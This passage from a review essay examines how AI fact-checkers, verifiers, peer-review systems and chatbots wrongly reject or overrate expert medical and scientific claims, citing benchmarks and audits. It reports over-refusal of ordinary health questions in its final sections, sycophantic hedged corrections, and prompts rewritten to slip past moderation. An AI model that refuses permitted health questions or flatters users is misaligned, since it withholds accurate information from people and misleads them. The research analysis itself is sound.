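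When all five sentences are nearly neutral, the small remaining weight decides the verdict. For one supported claim in CliniFact, 96% of the weight was neutral. The other 4% was split 51.7% to 48.3% in favour of support, just short of the required 52%, so DeBERTa answered "not enough evidence". More often, the remainder favoured one side enough to produce a verdict of supported or contradicted. DeBERTa labelled 697 CliniFact claims as contradicted, all of them wrongly.

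DeBERTa and Qwen3 agreed on only 31% of claims. When they disagreed, Qwen3, the larger model, was right about three quarters of the time, but the rule discarded its answer. The rule corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts and overturned 133 of its right ones. The share of supported claims that the system confirmed fell from 63% to 49%, and it rejected the rest. Qwen3's "support" verdicts became no more reliable, with 94% correct both before and after.

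The share of supported claims that Mistral confirmed fell from 82% to 62%, but its "support" verdicts were right more often, 82% of the time instead of 75%.

A veto of this kind always makes the system stricter, but it makes the system better only if the second checker has information the first lacks. The validation rules in Pavlíček and colleagues' pipeline, another safeguard, also mostly added hedges, overturning definite verdicts on claims with complete evidence. Still, when Qwen3 and DeBERTa agreed, their shared verdict was right 91% of the time. A developer could therefore use agreement to decide which claims a person should look at, without changing the first model's verdict.

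### One accurate statement in 35

Larger models do much better on a small set of medical statements. In *Detection of Medical Misinformation in Hemangioma Patient Education*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 82 statements about haemangiomas (benign growths of blood vessels, common in babies) and related conditions from social media, medical websites, guidelines and journals. Two specialists working independently, with a third to settle disagreements, labelled 47 statements as rumours and 35 as accurate. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, then classified each statement as a rumour or accurate.

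The headline scores do not include a false rejection rate, but the number of false rejections can be calculated from them. DeepSeek-R1's recall of 0.957 means that it caught 45 of the 47 rumours. Its precision of 0.978 means that 45 of its 46 "rumour" verdicts were right, so it wrongly rejected one accurate statement. Its accuracy of 0.963 confirms this, because it corresponds to 79 right answers out of 82, leaving two missed rumours and one false rejection.

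DeepSeek-R1's false rejection rate was therefore one in 35, or about 3%. ChatGPT-4o's scores imply it caught 42 rumours and wrongly flagged two or three accurate statements, as its precision of 0.940 falls between the values those counts would give. With only 35 accurate statements, even DeepSeek-R1's result is compatible with a true rate as high as 15%.

The gap between this 3% and Qwen3's 37% does not show that the problem has gone away. As in the chlorphenamine test, the models had to pick one of two labels, which left no room for a hedged verdict. The statements probably also differed in style, and a line from a guideline may be easy to recognise as such. ChatGPT-4o did hedge in its explanations, and Wang and colleagues complain that it hedged on rumours. It gave a reserved answer to the unsupported claim that sunlight makes haemangiomas worse, while DeepSeek-R1 plainly rejected the claim.

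In the same field, specialists now classify what they used to call a "cavernous haemangioma" as a kind of venous malformation, but the old name is still common online. A model trained mainly on older pages could mark a specialist's correct terminology as wrong.

### A verifier for heart guidelines

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) provide the most detailed audit of wrong flags in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 clinical questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into single claims, retrieved five passages for each claim from four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, and marked the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims. Masimov and colleagues repeated this three times with each of four search methods, then reviewed every first-round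 refutation by hand.

The verifier issued 606 refutations. In 284 of them, the claim contradicted the guideline. In 235, the claim agreed with the guideline and the verifier was wrong. Another 50 claims were correct according to another source and did not directly contradict the guideline, and 37 matched a different edition of it. So at least 39% of the refutations were wrong, or 47% including the 50 claims supported by another source.

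The verifier rejected about 2% of correct claims, not 39%. It accepted 14,274 claims, and a practising internist's blind review of 100 of them suggests that about 3% were wrong. That leaves about 13,800 correct claims that it accepted, compared with 235 or 285 correct claims that it refuted. The 2% figure is rough, partly because the accepted claims may include some that the verifier marked "unverifiable". It also counts the same claim again each time it came up in a different run.

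These numbers fit the formula for the share of flags that are wrong. Only about 5% of GPT-5.4's claims were false, and the verifier caught fewer than half of those, so even a 2% false rejection rate produced nearly as many wrong flags as right ones. A researcher who trusted the flags would have thought the verifier caught about twice as many errors as it did.

In the same audit, Masimov and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, re-judge the verifier's decisions using the same passages. Of 300 claims that the verifier had marked as supported, GPT-5.4 refuted 11. The internist found that three of these claims were wrong and eight were correct. GPT-5.4 therefore wrongly refuted eight of roughly 290 correct claims, or just under 3%, which is no better than the cheaper model's rate.

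It also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit counts as wrongly flagged. Either two models made the same mistake on the same hard claims, or some of those claims really were wrong. The second is possible because the internist confirmed the labels only for claims that the audit had provisionally marked as real errors. Masimov and colleagues list the 113 as cases to re-examine. If all of them were wrong, the share of flags that were mistaken would fall from 39% to about 20%.

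The pipeline rewrote claims that the verifier refuted, so wrong flags did more damage here than they would in a system that only labels claims. The verifier refuted 160 distinct claims, 75 of them by mistake. In 15 of those 75 cases, rewriting turned a correct claim into a false one, and in another 17 it weakened the claim until the verifier no longer refuted it. Rewriting introduced about a third of the genuine errors that remained in the final answers.

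The pipeline was still worthwhile by its own standard, since only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. The audit also suggests a simple way to reduce the harm, which is to rewrite claims that the verifier refuted under all four search methods and leave claims that it refuted under only one for a person to check. Claims in the first group were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% in the second.

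### Archives of fact-checks

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test of five models, using 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated. About a sixth of the claims were about health and pandemics. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o was the most accurate when it gave an answer, at 73%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave no verdict on only 10% of the claims and was right 64% of the time.

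The 43% covers true and false claims together, so it is not a rate of unwarranted hedges. Saju and colleagues do not break the results down by whether the claim was true, so one cannot tell from their figures how many accurate claims any of the models rejected. The "facts" in the title are claims phrased as facts, whether true or not, so the title does not mean that true claims were harder. GPT-4o was right on 65% of claims phrased as facts, compared with 79% of claims phrased as opinions.

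In one of their sample claims, a Serbian speaker said in 2011 that the country's farm exports were up 40% on the previous year. Fact-checkers rated this true, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B called it false. GPT-4o and the larger Llama gave no verdict, and only Mixtral, the least accurate model overall, got it right.

GPT-4o withheld a verdict more often on newer claims, doing so for 52% of those from August 2024 onwards. This is reasonable for a model whose training data ended in 2023, but it would particularly affect researchers, because new findings cannot appear in older training data.

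### Evidence that models favour true claims

Some studies suggest the opposite. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had two models write news stories based on false premises, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They then split the stories into individual claims by hand and checked each one. GPT-4o's stories contained 697 claims, of which 165 were true. The researchers asked GPT-4o to judge these claims first from memory, then with web search results.

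| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, from memory | True claims, with search | False claims, from memory | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 68% | 39% | 72% |
| Wrong | 2% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| None | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

Answering from memory, GPT-4o judged true claims far more accurately than false ones, and it called only four of the 165 true claims false. Yao and colleagues suggest that true statements are more likely to have appeared in the training data. That would make it easier for the model to recognize an established medical fact than a recent result known to a few specialists.

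Search removed the advantage. It nearly doubled the share of false claims GPT-4o got right, but it also increased the share of true claims GPT-4o called false sixfold. The share of true claims it did not confirm at all rose from 13% to 32%. With search, GPT-4o gave 92 wrong verdicts on true and false claims together. Of these, 55 followed irrelevant search results, 27 came from bad reasoning, and 10 occurred when the search found nothing. Yao and colleagues suspect that the prompt contributed to errors of this last kind, because it introduced the search results and then showed an empty list, which GPT-4o may have taken as a sign that the claim was false.

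These were news claims, many about local events, and a search on a well-studied drug would return better material. But a search on an expert's claim about a rare disease may return few pages about it and many that are only loosely related, as with local news. Search engines are the usual remedy for a model's outdated knowledge, but this result suggests they can increase false rejections when the search results are poor.

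Models can also fail to correct false claims. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements taken from exam questions in five languages. In one condition, the user asked whether the statement was true. In the others, a student asking for study resources or a professor asking for papers mentioned the statement in passing. The models objected in only 65% of their replies to the students and professors. Typically, fewer than half of those objections said outright that the statement was wrong, and many replies mixed praise or agreement with the correction.

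In an experiment with 300 people, English speakers rated a false statement as inaccurate only 29% of the time after reading an indirect objection to it, and 47% of the time after reading an explicit one.

This is evidence of false acceptance. The study gives no matching rates for true statements, so it does not show that false rejections are rare. The same model also behaved differently depending on what the user asked for, and the models objected most when asked for a verdict. Most tests of false rejection ask for a verdict, so they may overstate how often a model would challenge an accurate claim in ordinary conversation but still be a fair guide to automated fact-checking.

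To try to get the models to object to more of the false statements, the researchers made each reply begin with "Wait a minute". The models did object to more of them, but in some cases they also objected to more true statements.

### Whole papers

An AI peer reviewer reads a manuscript and lists its errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve such systems on 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They planted 357 errors in copies of the papers, ranging from a changed sign in an equation to a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. They also gave each system an unaltered copy of every paper to see what it would flag without planted errors.

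The best systems found most of the planted errors. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, found 71% in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions found 61% and 81%. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence prompt found only 12% in astrophysics.

A flag on a clean copy can be correct, because preprints contain mistakes, so the researchers checked the flags. Another model first picked out the clear accusations from each review, setting aside tentative or debatable criticisms. A program redid the calculations for numerical accusations. Panels of models with access to the cited papers judged accusations about citations, and other panels judged the general ones. Each flag was classified as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

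For most systems, the false-positive rate was below 10%, and flags on mathematics were the main source of error. That is good compared with the cardiology verifier, but other AI models did most of the checking, and the researchers compared their procedure with a human's judgement on only one paper. They used Skepthical's own mathematics module to determine which mathematical flags were wrong, both for Skepthical and for its competitors. They did not count hedged criticisms, although an author or editor who reads "the derivation may be flawed" could still take it seriously.

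The figure is also a share of flags, not of papers. Suppose a reviewer makes 12 clear accusations per paper and 8% of them are wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, 63% of papers will receive at least one false accusation. Authors care about the share of papers affected, and so do editors who might reject a paper over a single serious error. To measure it, researchers would need to run the system on papers that experts had checked thoroughly and found sound, then count how many it faulted.

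Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), by Son, Hong and colleagues, introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 real errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Some of the other 94% may have been real errors that nobody had noticed, since a flag counted as correct only if it matched an error already on the list. The result is also well over a year old, and the systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' audit use much stronger models. SPOT includes no sound papers, so it cannot measure how often a system would fault one.

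### Error hunters and authors' reputations

Two projects have applied this kind of checking to the published literature. Both were responses to a widely reported 2024 study of black plastic kitchen utensils, which overstated the danger from a flame retardant because of an arithmetic mistake that an AI model could spot in seconds. *Nature* reported in March 2025 that the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort, had checked about 500 papers, and that YesNoError, a venture with its own cryptocurrency, had checked more than 37,000.

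The Black Spatula Project put its error rate at about 10%. YesNoError had examined only about 100 of its flags, all mathematical. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said about 90% of the authors had replied and all but one of them had agreed with the flag, which would mean that about 1% were wrong. Nick Brown, a research-integrity specialist, examined 40 papers that YesNoError's website had flagged and found false positives in 14, including a claim that a figure was missing when it was there.

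These figures conflict less than they appear to, because Schlicht's sample consisted of mathematical errors, which an author can confirm by redoing the calculation, while Brown examined whatever the site had posted. Neither sample is large, and all three figures again describe flags rather than sound papers. But if Brown's 35% held across the site, a tool that checked tens of thousands of papers would wrongly report errors in the work of many authors.

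Michèle Nuijten, who studies research methods at Tilburg University, warned in the same article that pointing to mistakes that don't exist could damage people's reputations. The damage from a wrong flag depends heavily on who sees it. The Black Spatula Project looked for specialists to check its findings before taking them privately to the authors, a step that its founder, Steve Newman, called the project's main bottleneck. YesNoError posted its flags on a public website, many before any person had checked them.

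## Tests of AI confidence against expert consensus

Specialists often grade how certain a finding is, and an AI system can get the finding right but the certainty wrong. It understates the evidence if it calls a well-proven treatment "promising but unproven", and overstates it if it calls a barely tested treatment "effective". Researchers can measure both errors by comparing a model's confidence with the experts' grades.

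### How experts grade certainty

In medicine, the usual scale is GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence for a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Cochrane, a non-profit that produces systematic reviews, attaches these grades to its results. A grade is separate from the size of the effect. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) reproduces part of a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. A single dose of one vaccine cut cases by about 40% at six months, and the reviewers rated this evidence as high-certainty. Two doses cut cases by 64% at two years, but the reviewers rated that evidence as moderate-certainty, probably because the two trials behind the figure found different reductions, 76% and 45%.

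The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and quantity of the evidence and how much specialists agree. Few "very low" statements reach the final reports.

Neither scale gives the probability that a claim is true. A low GRADE rating means better trials could well change the result, and the treatment may still work. A fact-checker that treated "low certainty" as "false" would reject many claims that specialists accept with reservations.

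### Why the direction of the error matters

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 60–70% or 70–80%. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. If bin *m* holds $n_m$ of the *N* answers, with average confidence $\bar q_m$ and a share $a_m$ correct, then

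$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\bar q_m-a_m\bigr|$$

A score of zero is perfect. But the absolute value removes the direction of each gap, so a model that is 20 points too doubtful gets the same score as one that is 20 points too sure. Opposite errors can also cancel out within a bin. Both problems go away if researchers subtract the experts' confidence *e* from the model's confidence *q*, keep the sign, and average separately for each expert grade *k*:

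$$G_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}(q_i-e_i)$$

$G_k$ is negative when a model's confidence is too low and positive when it is too high. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 200 claims.

| | Well-established claims | Thinly supported claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Number that are true | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Experts' average confidence | 95% | 45% | 70% |
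| Model's average confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model minus experts | −25 points | +25 points | 0 |

The model is 70% confident and 70% of the claims are true, so its expected calibration error and its signed gap for all 200 claims are both zero. Only the separate columns show that the model is underconfident in established claims and overconfident in weak ones. A system that warned readers about every claim in which this model was less than 75% confident would wrongly flag all 95 true, well-established claims.

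### Guessing the IPCC's confidence

*ClimateX* (2023) introduced a set of 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's latest full assessment, each with the confidence level its scientists assigned. In the test, a model sees a sentence without its level and has to guess the level. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) repeated the test with newer models on 300 of the sentences. It scored "low" as 0, "medium" as 1, "high" as 2 and "very high" as 3, so a bias of +1 means that a model's guesses averaged one step too high.

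| | Exact matches | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | +0.030 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.066 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.283 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% | −0.001 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | +0.444 |
| Three college-educated non-experts | 36.2% | not given |

Most models overestimated the experts' confidence, especially for statements that the IPCC had graded "low" or "medium". Llama 3 8B gave the wrong confidence level for 59% of the statements, but its bias was almost exactly zero because its guesses were too high about as much as they were too low.

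A model that is overconfident on average can still underrate the findings scientists are surest of. For each step up in the experts' grade, the models' guesses rose by only 0.05 to 0.36 of a step. Mixtral-8x22B had the steepest rise and a bias of +0.418. If the 300 statements averaged the middle of the scale, the model rated "low" statements about 1.4 steps too high and "very high" ones about half a step too low.

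Lacombe and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident and less accurate as they increased its budget for step-by-step reasoning beyond a modest amount.

Search nearly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information may matter more than reasoning. However, the IPCC prints the confidence level in brackets at the end of each of these sentences. A search that found the sentence would also have found the answer, so the 89% may mostly measure how well the model looks things up. That skill is useful to a fact-checker when experts have already graded the claim, but the score is little evidence of how well the model would judge a new, ungraded claim.

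### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

Polzak and colleagues tested whether models could weigh medical evidence for themselves. They turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, such as how the stimulant methylphenidate affects fatigue compared with a placebo. They gave 24 models the abstracts or full text of the studies the reviewers had used. The models had to choose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

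The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. The models agreed with the reviewers more often when the reviewers graded the evidence more highly. They did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. Their errors were therefore mainly overconfident.

One question was whether daily COVID-19 testing of school contacts led to more or fewer infections than ten days of isolation. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. None of the 24 models answered correctly. DeepSeek V3, given the same study, answered "no difference" without mentioning either problem.

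DeepSeek V3 sometimes hedged when the evidence didn't warrant it. Asked whether surgical drains affect the formation of lymphocysts (pockets of fluid that can form after lymph nodes are removed), it found that two studies disagreed and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the studies and found no significant difference.

But that hedge may have been reasonable. The annotators labelled any finding of "no significant difference" as "no difference", even though a small set of studies can miss a real difference. The models often confused "no difference" with "uncertain effect", and some of that confusion may come from the labels. The annotators also labelled "may reduce" as "lower", which removed the reviewers' hedge. A model that answered "uncertain" would lose the point for being only slightly more cautious than the reviewers.

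Polzak and colleagues also argue that models lack scepticism, partly because DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 itself reached the right answer from that study alone. The link between accuracy and the reviewers' GRADE ratings is better evidence because it does not depend on a model's judgement.

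All 24 models are now well behind current ones. Among them, gains from increasing model size became small beyond about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and extra training on medical text generally lowered accuracy.

### The complaint that AI never says "we don't know"

McNeil (2026), founder of the evidence service Metafact, argues in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* that the main problem with AI health answers is too little doubt. He writes that AI almost never answers "we don't know", even though much of medicine rests on thin evidence. In a random sample of Cochrane reviews covering 1,567 health interventions, only about one in ten interventions had high-certainty evidence on its main outcome. The best evidence was of moderate certainty for 30%, low for 34% and very low for 24%.

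These figures show why overconfidence is a serious risk, but also that a strict checker could wrongly reject many claims. A checker that called everything below high certainty "unproven" would flag about nine in ten interventions, including the 30% with moderate evidence. People make this mistake too. In the IAI TV interview *John Ioannidis*, the Stanford professor cites a finding that only 5.6% of 1,567 interventions had high-quality evidence of benefit. The article's online summary says "94% of medical treatments lack evidence of benefits", a much stronger claim.

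McNeil also cites an audit that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open*. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), the team put 50 questions to each of five popular chatbots in February 2025, and two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the chatbots refused only two of the 250 prompts and consistently answered with high confidence.

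The low refusal rate is weak support for McNeil's complaint because it cannot show that chatbots fail to admit real uncertainty. By McNeil's own account, every question had a clear evidence-based answer, and the researchers worded each one to nudge the chatbot towards a wrong answer, so "We don't know" would have been a mistake on all of them. The audit also found the opposite fault. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* quotes its criticism of hedging that gave "false balance between scientific and non-scientific information". A chatbot that presents an established finding as one side of a debate casts unwarranted doubt on it, however confident it sounds.

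Polzak and colleagues' results are better evidence for the complaint, because reviewers could not answer some of their questions. Experts who complain that AI doubts established findings may also be right. A model whose confidence varies too little with the evidence will be too sure of weak claims and too doubtful of strong ones, as Mixtral apparently was on the climate statements.

### What happens when a prompt asks for scepticism

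In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a model to be sceptical reduces its overconfidence, using nine models. They kept 203 of Polzak and colleagues' questions, all with a definite answer of "higher", "lower" or "no difference". They also made altered copies that replaced the real treatment, throughout the question and the studies, with a made-up word, an unrelated treatment, an everyday object or a poison. In one copy, a trial of a way to start HIV treatment sooner became a trial of a ladder.

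Without the studies, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the altered treatments. Once they had the studies, they mostly answered as they did for the real treatments. Up to 80% of the responses about poisons showed no sign that anything was wrong.

The sceptical prompt told the models to question whether each study was valid and plausible, and to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence looked weak. It increased "uncertain" answers and reduced agreement with the reviews, but did little to make the models doubt the absurd cases more than the real ones. Even with this prompt, replacing a real treatment raised a model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Telling the model to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference.

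The Cochrane reviewers had reached a conclusion on every unaltered question, so each "uncertain" answer was an unwarranted hedge. In signal detection terms, the sceptical prompt seems to have raised the threshold for accepting evidence without much improving the ability to tell sound evidence from bad. A developer who added it to a medical fact-checker would catch some bad evidence but should also expect to reject sound evidence more often.

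Reading the models' internal probabilities would not have fixed this, because the median probability of the chosen answer stayed above 90% under the sceptical prompt in the models that expose them. Mo and colleagues also tried having a second model flag implausible evidence in advance. This somewhat increased recognition of the problem, but the models still tended to follow the studies.

Polzak and colleagues got a similar result when they prompted models to grade each study's design before answering. The prompt helped the weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points.

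### When the experts have changed their minds

A model trained on old text can match an outdated expert consensus. GPT-3.5's training data, for instance, stopped in September 2021, before the IPCC released two of the three volumes that the climate statements came from. Even if the training text includes a new guideline, it may contain many more pages repeating the old one.

*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) examines what models have memorised by asking them questions based on Cochrane reviews without supplying any documents. Supplying the current guideline is a less effective remedy than one might expect. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations. They gave the models the updated guidance, then checked whether the answers recognised each revision and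 applied it in full.

Every model recognised more revisions than it fully applied, with a gap of 20 percentage points even for the strongest. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, recognised the revision in 91% of its answers but fully applied it in only 59%. About 80% of its answers were clinically correct, so many of the incomplete ones were still acceptable. Two clinicians also reviewed an enriched sample of 300 answers. Of the 144 that applied the revision incompletely, they judged 61 clinically incorrect.

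Mo and colleagues found that models follow whatever studies they receive, but their task was different. They asked for a single label, which a model could read from the studies. A clinical recommendation has several parts, such as who should get a drug, at what dose and for how long, and a model can update one part while keeping the old version of another. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised guidance, it kept less outdated content and was clinically correct more often, but it did not apply significantly more revisions in full.

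Zeng and colleagues tested recommendations, so their figures are not false rejection rates. But the figures suggest that an AI fact-checker given the current guideline could still qualify a correct claim with a condition that experts have dropped. A fact-checker can also have the wrong edition, as the verifier in Masimov and colleagues' audit sometimes did.

### America.gov and the choice of authority

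All these tests require someone to choose which experts count. The US government made that choice openly on September 29, 2026, when it launched America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot, and promised "simple answers only from official government sources". Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) describes official sources disagreeing with officials at the launch of the US government's AI chatbot. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering certain political questions, though it still contradicted some of his other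 claims. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers about the election while others got refusals.

Government records about an election do not change when a new president takes office, which helps explain the early answers. But a chatbot's operator can replace an accurate answer with a refusal within hours. Inconsistent refusals are also hard to measure, because a tester who asks a question once may get an answer when other users were refused.

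Health is a harder case because the agencies' leaders can also change the official pages. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some right and others wrong. The chatbot's health answers cite agencies under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

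Gounder published the results one day after the launch, so they describe a system that its operators were still changing. The test can find serious mistakes, but its sample is too small to show that they are rare. Even if a chatbot answered 37 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 9%.

When an official page matches the specialist consensus, limiting a chatbot to official sources is a sensible protection against false claims elsewhere on the web. If the page is out of date, the chatbot will make the same errors as a model with old training data. If an agency has rewritten the page to call an established finding unproven, a chatbot that always follows its instructions will reject the accurate claim. Mo and colleagues' results suggest that the chatbot would be unlikely to challenge the page, since their models accepted studies reporting that poisons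 had medical benefits.

A test scored against the official pages would count none of those rejections as errors and would mark a chatbot wrong for agreeing with the specialists. The National Academies' definition of misinformation depends on the weight of the scientific evidence, so the official page would be misinformation under that definition. An evaluator therefore needs a standard that the chatbot's operator does not control and a way to settle disagreements among experts.

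The official label could also make such an error spread further. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites recent research suggesting that people can be more willing to share a false claim when it is attributed to an authoritative source.

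## Refusals of ordinary medical and biological questions

A chatbot can refuse an ordinary health or biology question because it resembles a dangerous one. Tests of this over-refusal measure how often safeguards keep accurate information from people, not how often AI systems disbelieve experts.

### How safeguards come to block harmless questions

Some refusals come from safety training, in which developers show a model harmful requests and reward it for declining them. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler uses many of the same words as someone planning a poisoning. Unless the training also rewards the model for answering questions like the parent's, it may well refuse both.

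The other source of refusals is a safety classifier, which estimates how likely a request is to belong to a forbidden category and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Developers can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, so refusal rates can change quickly. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A classifier that catches these requests will tend to block some ordinary research as well.

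### Turning harmful requests into harmless ones

In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models for over-refusal with 31,920 borderline health prompts that they consider harmless. They modelled the benchmark on OR-Bench, a general set of 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Safer models tended to refuse more of the OR-Bench prompts (a rank correlation of 0.88).

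Zhang and colleagues built their prompts from seven existing collections of harmful requests, not from patients' questions. They used a keyword search and GPT-5 to pick out 2,306 requests about health, which GPT-5 sorted into seven categories: self-harm, drug abuse, unqualified medical advice, medical misinformation, biological and chemical harm, mental abuse, and health privacy. Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model with few restrictions, then rewrote them as 39,886 new prompts. Seven moderation models labeled each new prompt, and the researchers kept those that at least four models labeled harmless.

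The surviving prompts are probably not all harmless. Kimi-K2 was instructed to write in the style of scientific research or a clinical trial, to avoid language that might trigger moderation, to use metaphor if the original was too sensitive, and to "retain the original prompt intention". That is close to the disguise Anthropic describes. A prompt could survive even if three of the seven moderation models flagged it. Human annotators reviewed only a sample of 196 of the original harmful requests, and only to check their categories.

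Fifteen models refused to provide a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". This seems to mean adjusting the colours in skin images to support a false account of a pigmented growth. Zhang and colleagues describe the prompt as ambiguous, but many doctors would refuse to help with it too. Twenty-one models refused to explain how a breathing specialist's claims subtly change the public's understanding of climate and breathing. That question looks harmless, and GPT-5 answered it by analysing the specialist's rhetoric.

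Zhang and colleagues had another model, Grok-4, classify the intent behind the prompts as benign, dual-use (open to both good and bad uses) or malicious. It labelled some of the supposedly harmless prompts malicious, which is further evidence that some prompts were mislabelled. The published refusal rates therefore overstate over-refusal by an unknown amount.

### Which models refused

Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts by how many of the 30 models refused them. Their hard set contains 1,000 prompts that at least ten models refused, so the average refusal rate had to be at least a third. It was 42%. The highest rate was 81%, for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Because the researchers chose prompts that models had refused, these figures do not show how often models would refuse a patient's question. They are more useful for comparing models.

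| Model | All hard prompts refused | Medical misinformation | Biological and chemical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 68% | 83% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 61% | 70% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 42% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 62% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 22% | 74% |
| BioMistral-7B | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Two models with similar overall refusal rates can refuse very different prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 refused four times as many of the biology and chemistry prompts as Gemini 3 Pro, but fewer of the medical misinformation prompts. A doctor and a microbiologist could reasonably disagree about which model is more restrictive.

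Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models refuse more. Their results fit this conclusion poorly, since GPT-5 mini refused more than GPT-5, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. A model's developer seems to affect how often it refuses more than its size does.

The models that refused least were also less safe. Qwen-Max and two related models rejected fewer of the original harmful requests than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models did, and most of the specialised medical models rejected fewer still. So some of their low over-refusal probably reflects a more lenient threshold for answering rather than a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

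The medical misinformation category comes closest to the rejection of expert claims. Its original requests were for dangerous alternative treatments, support for vaccine conspiracy theories, or advice that contradicts medical evidence. A doctor might ask similar questions to understand a vaccine rumour and rebut it. On average, models refused 42% of the hard prompts in this category, the same rate as for the hard set overall. However, refusing to discuss a rumour is not the same as calling the doctor's rebuttal false.

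### Safe completion

A model can give a safe completion instead of refusing or fully complying. This means helping as much as possible without including details that would let someone do harm. If asked how a toxin damages nerves, for example, the model could explain the mechanism and the symptoms but not how to produce the toxin.

Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to OpenAI researchers, who in 2025 proposed training models on the safety of their answers rather than on whether a request looks dangerous. The training multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. A dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores little because it is unhelpful, so a careful partial answer can score higher than either.

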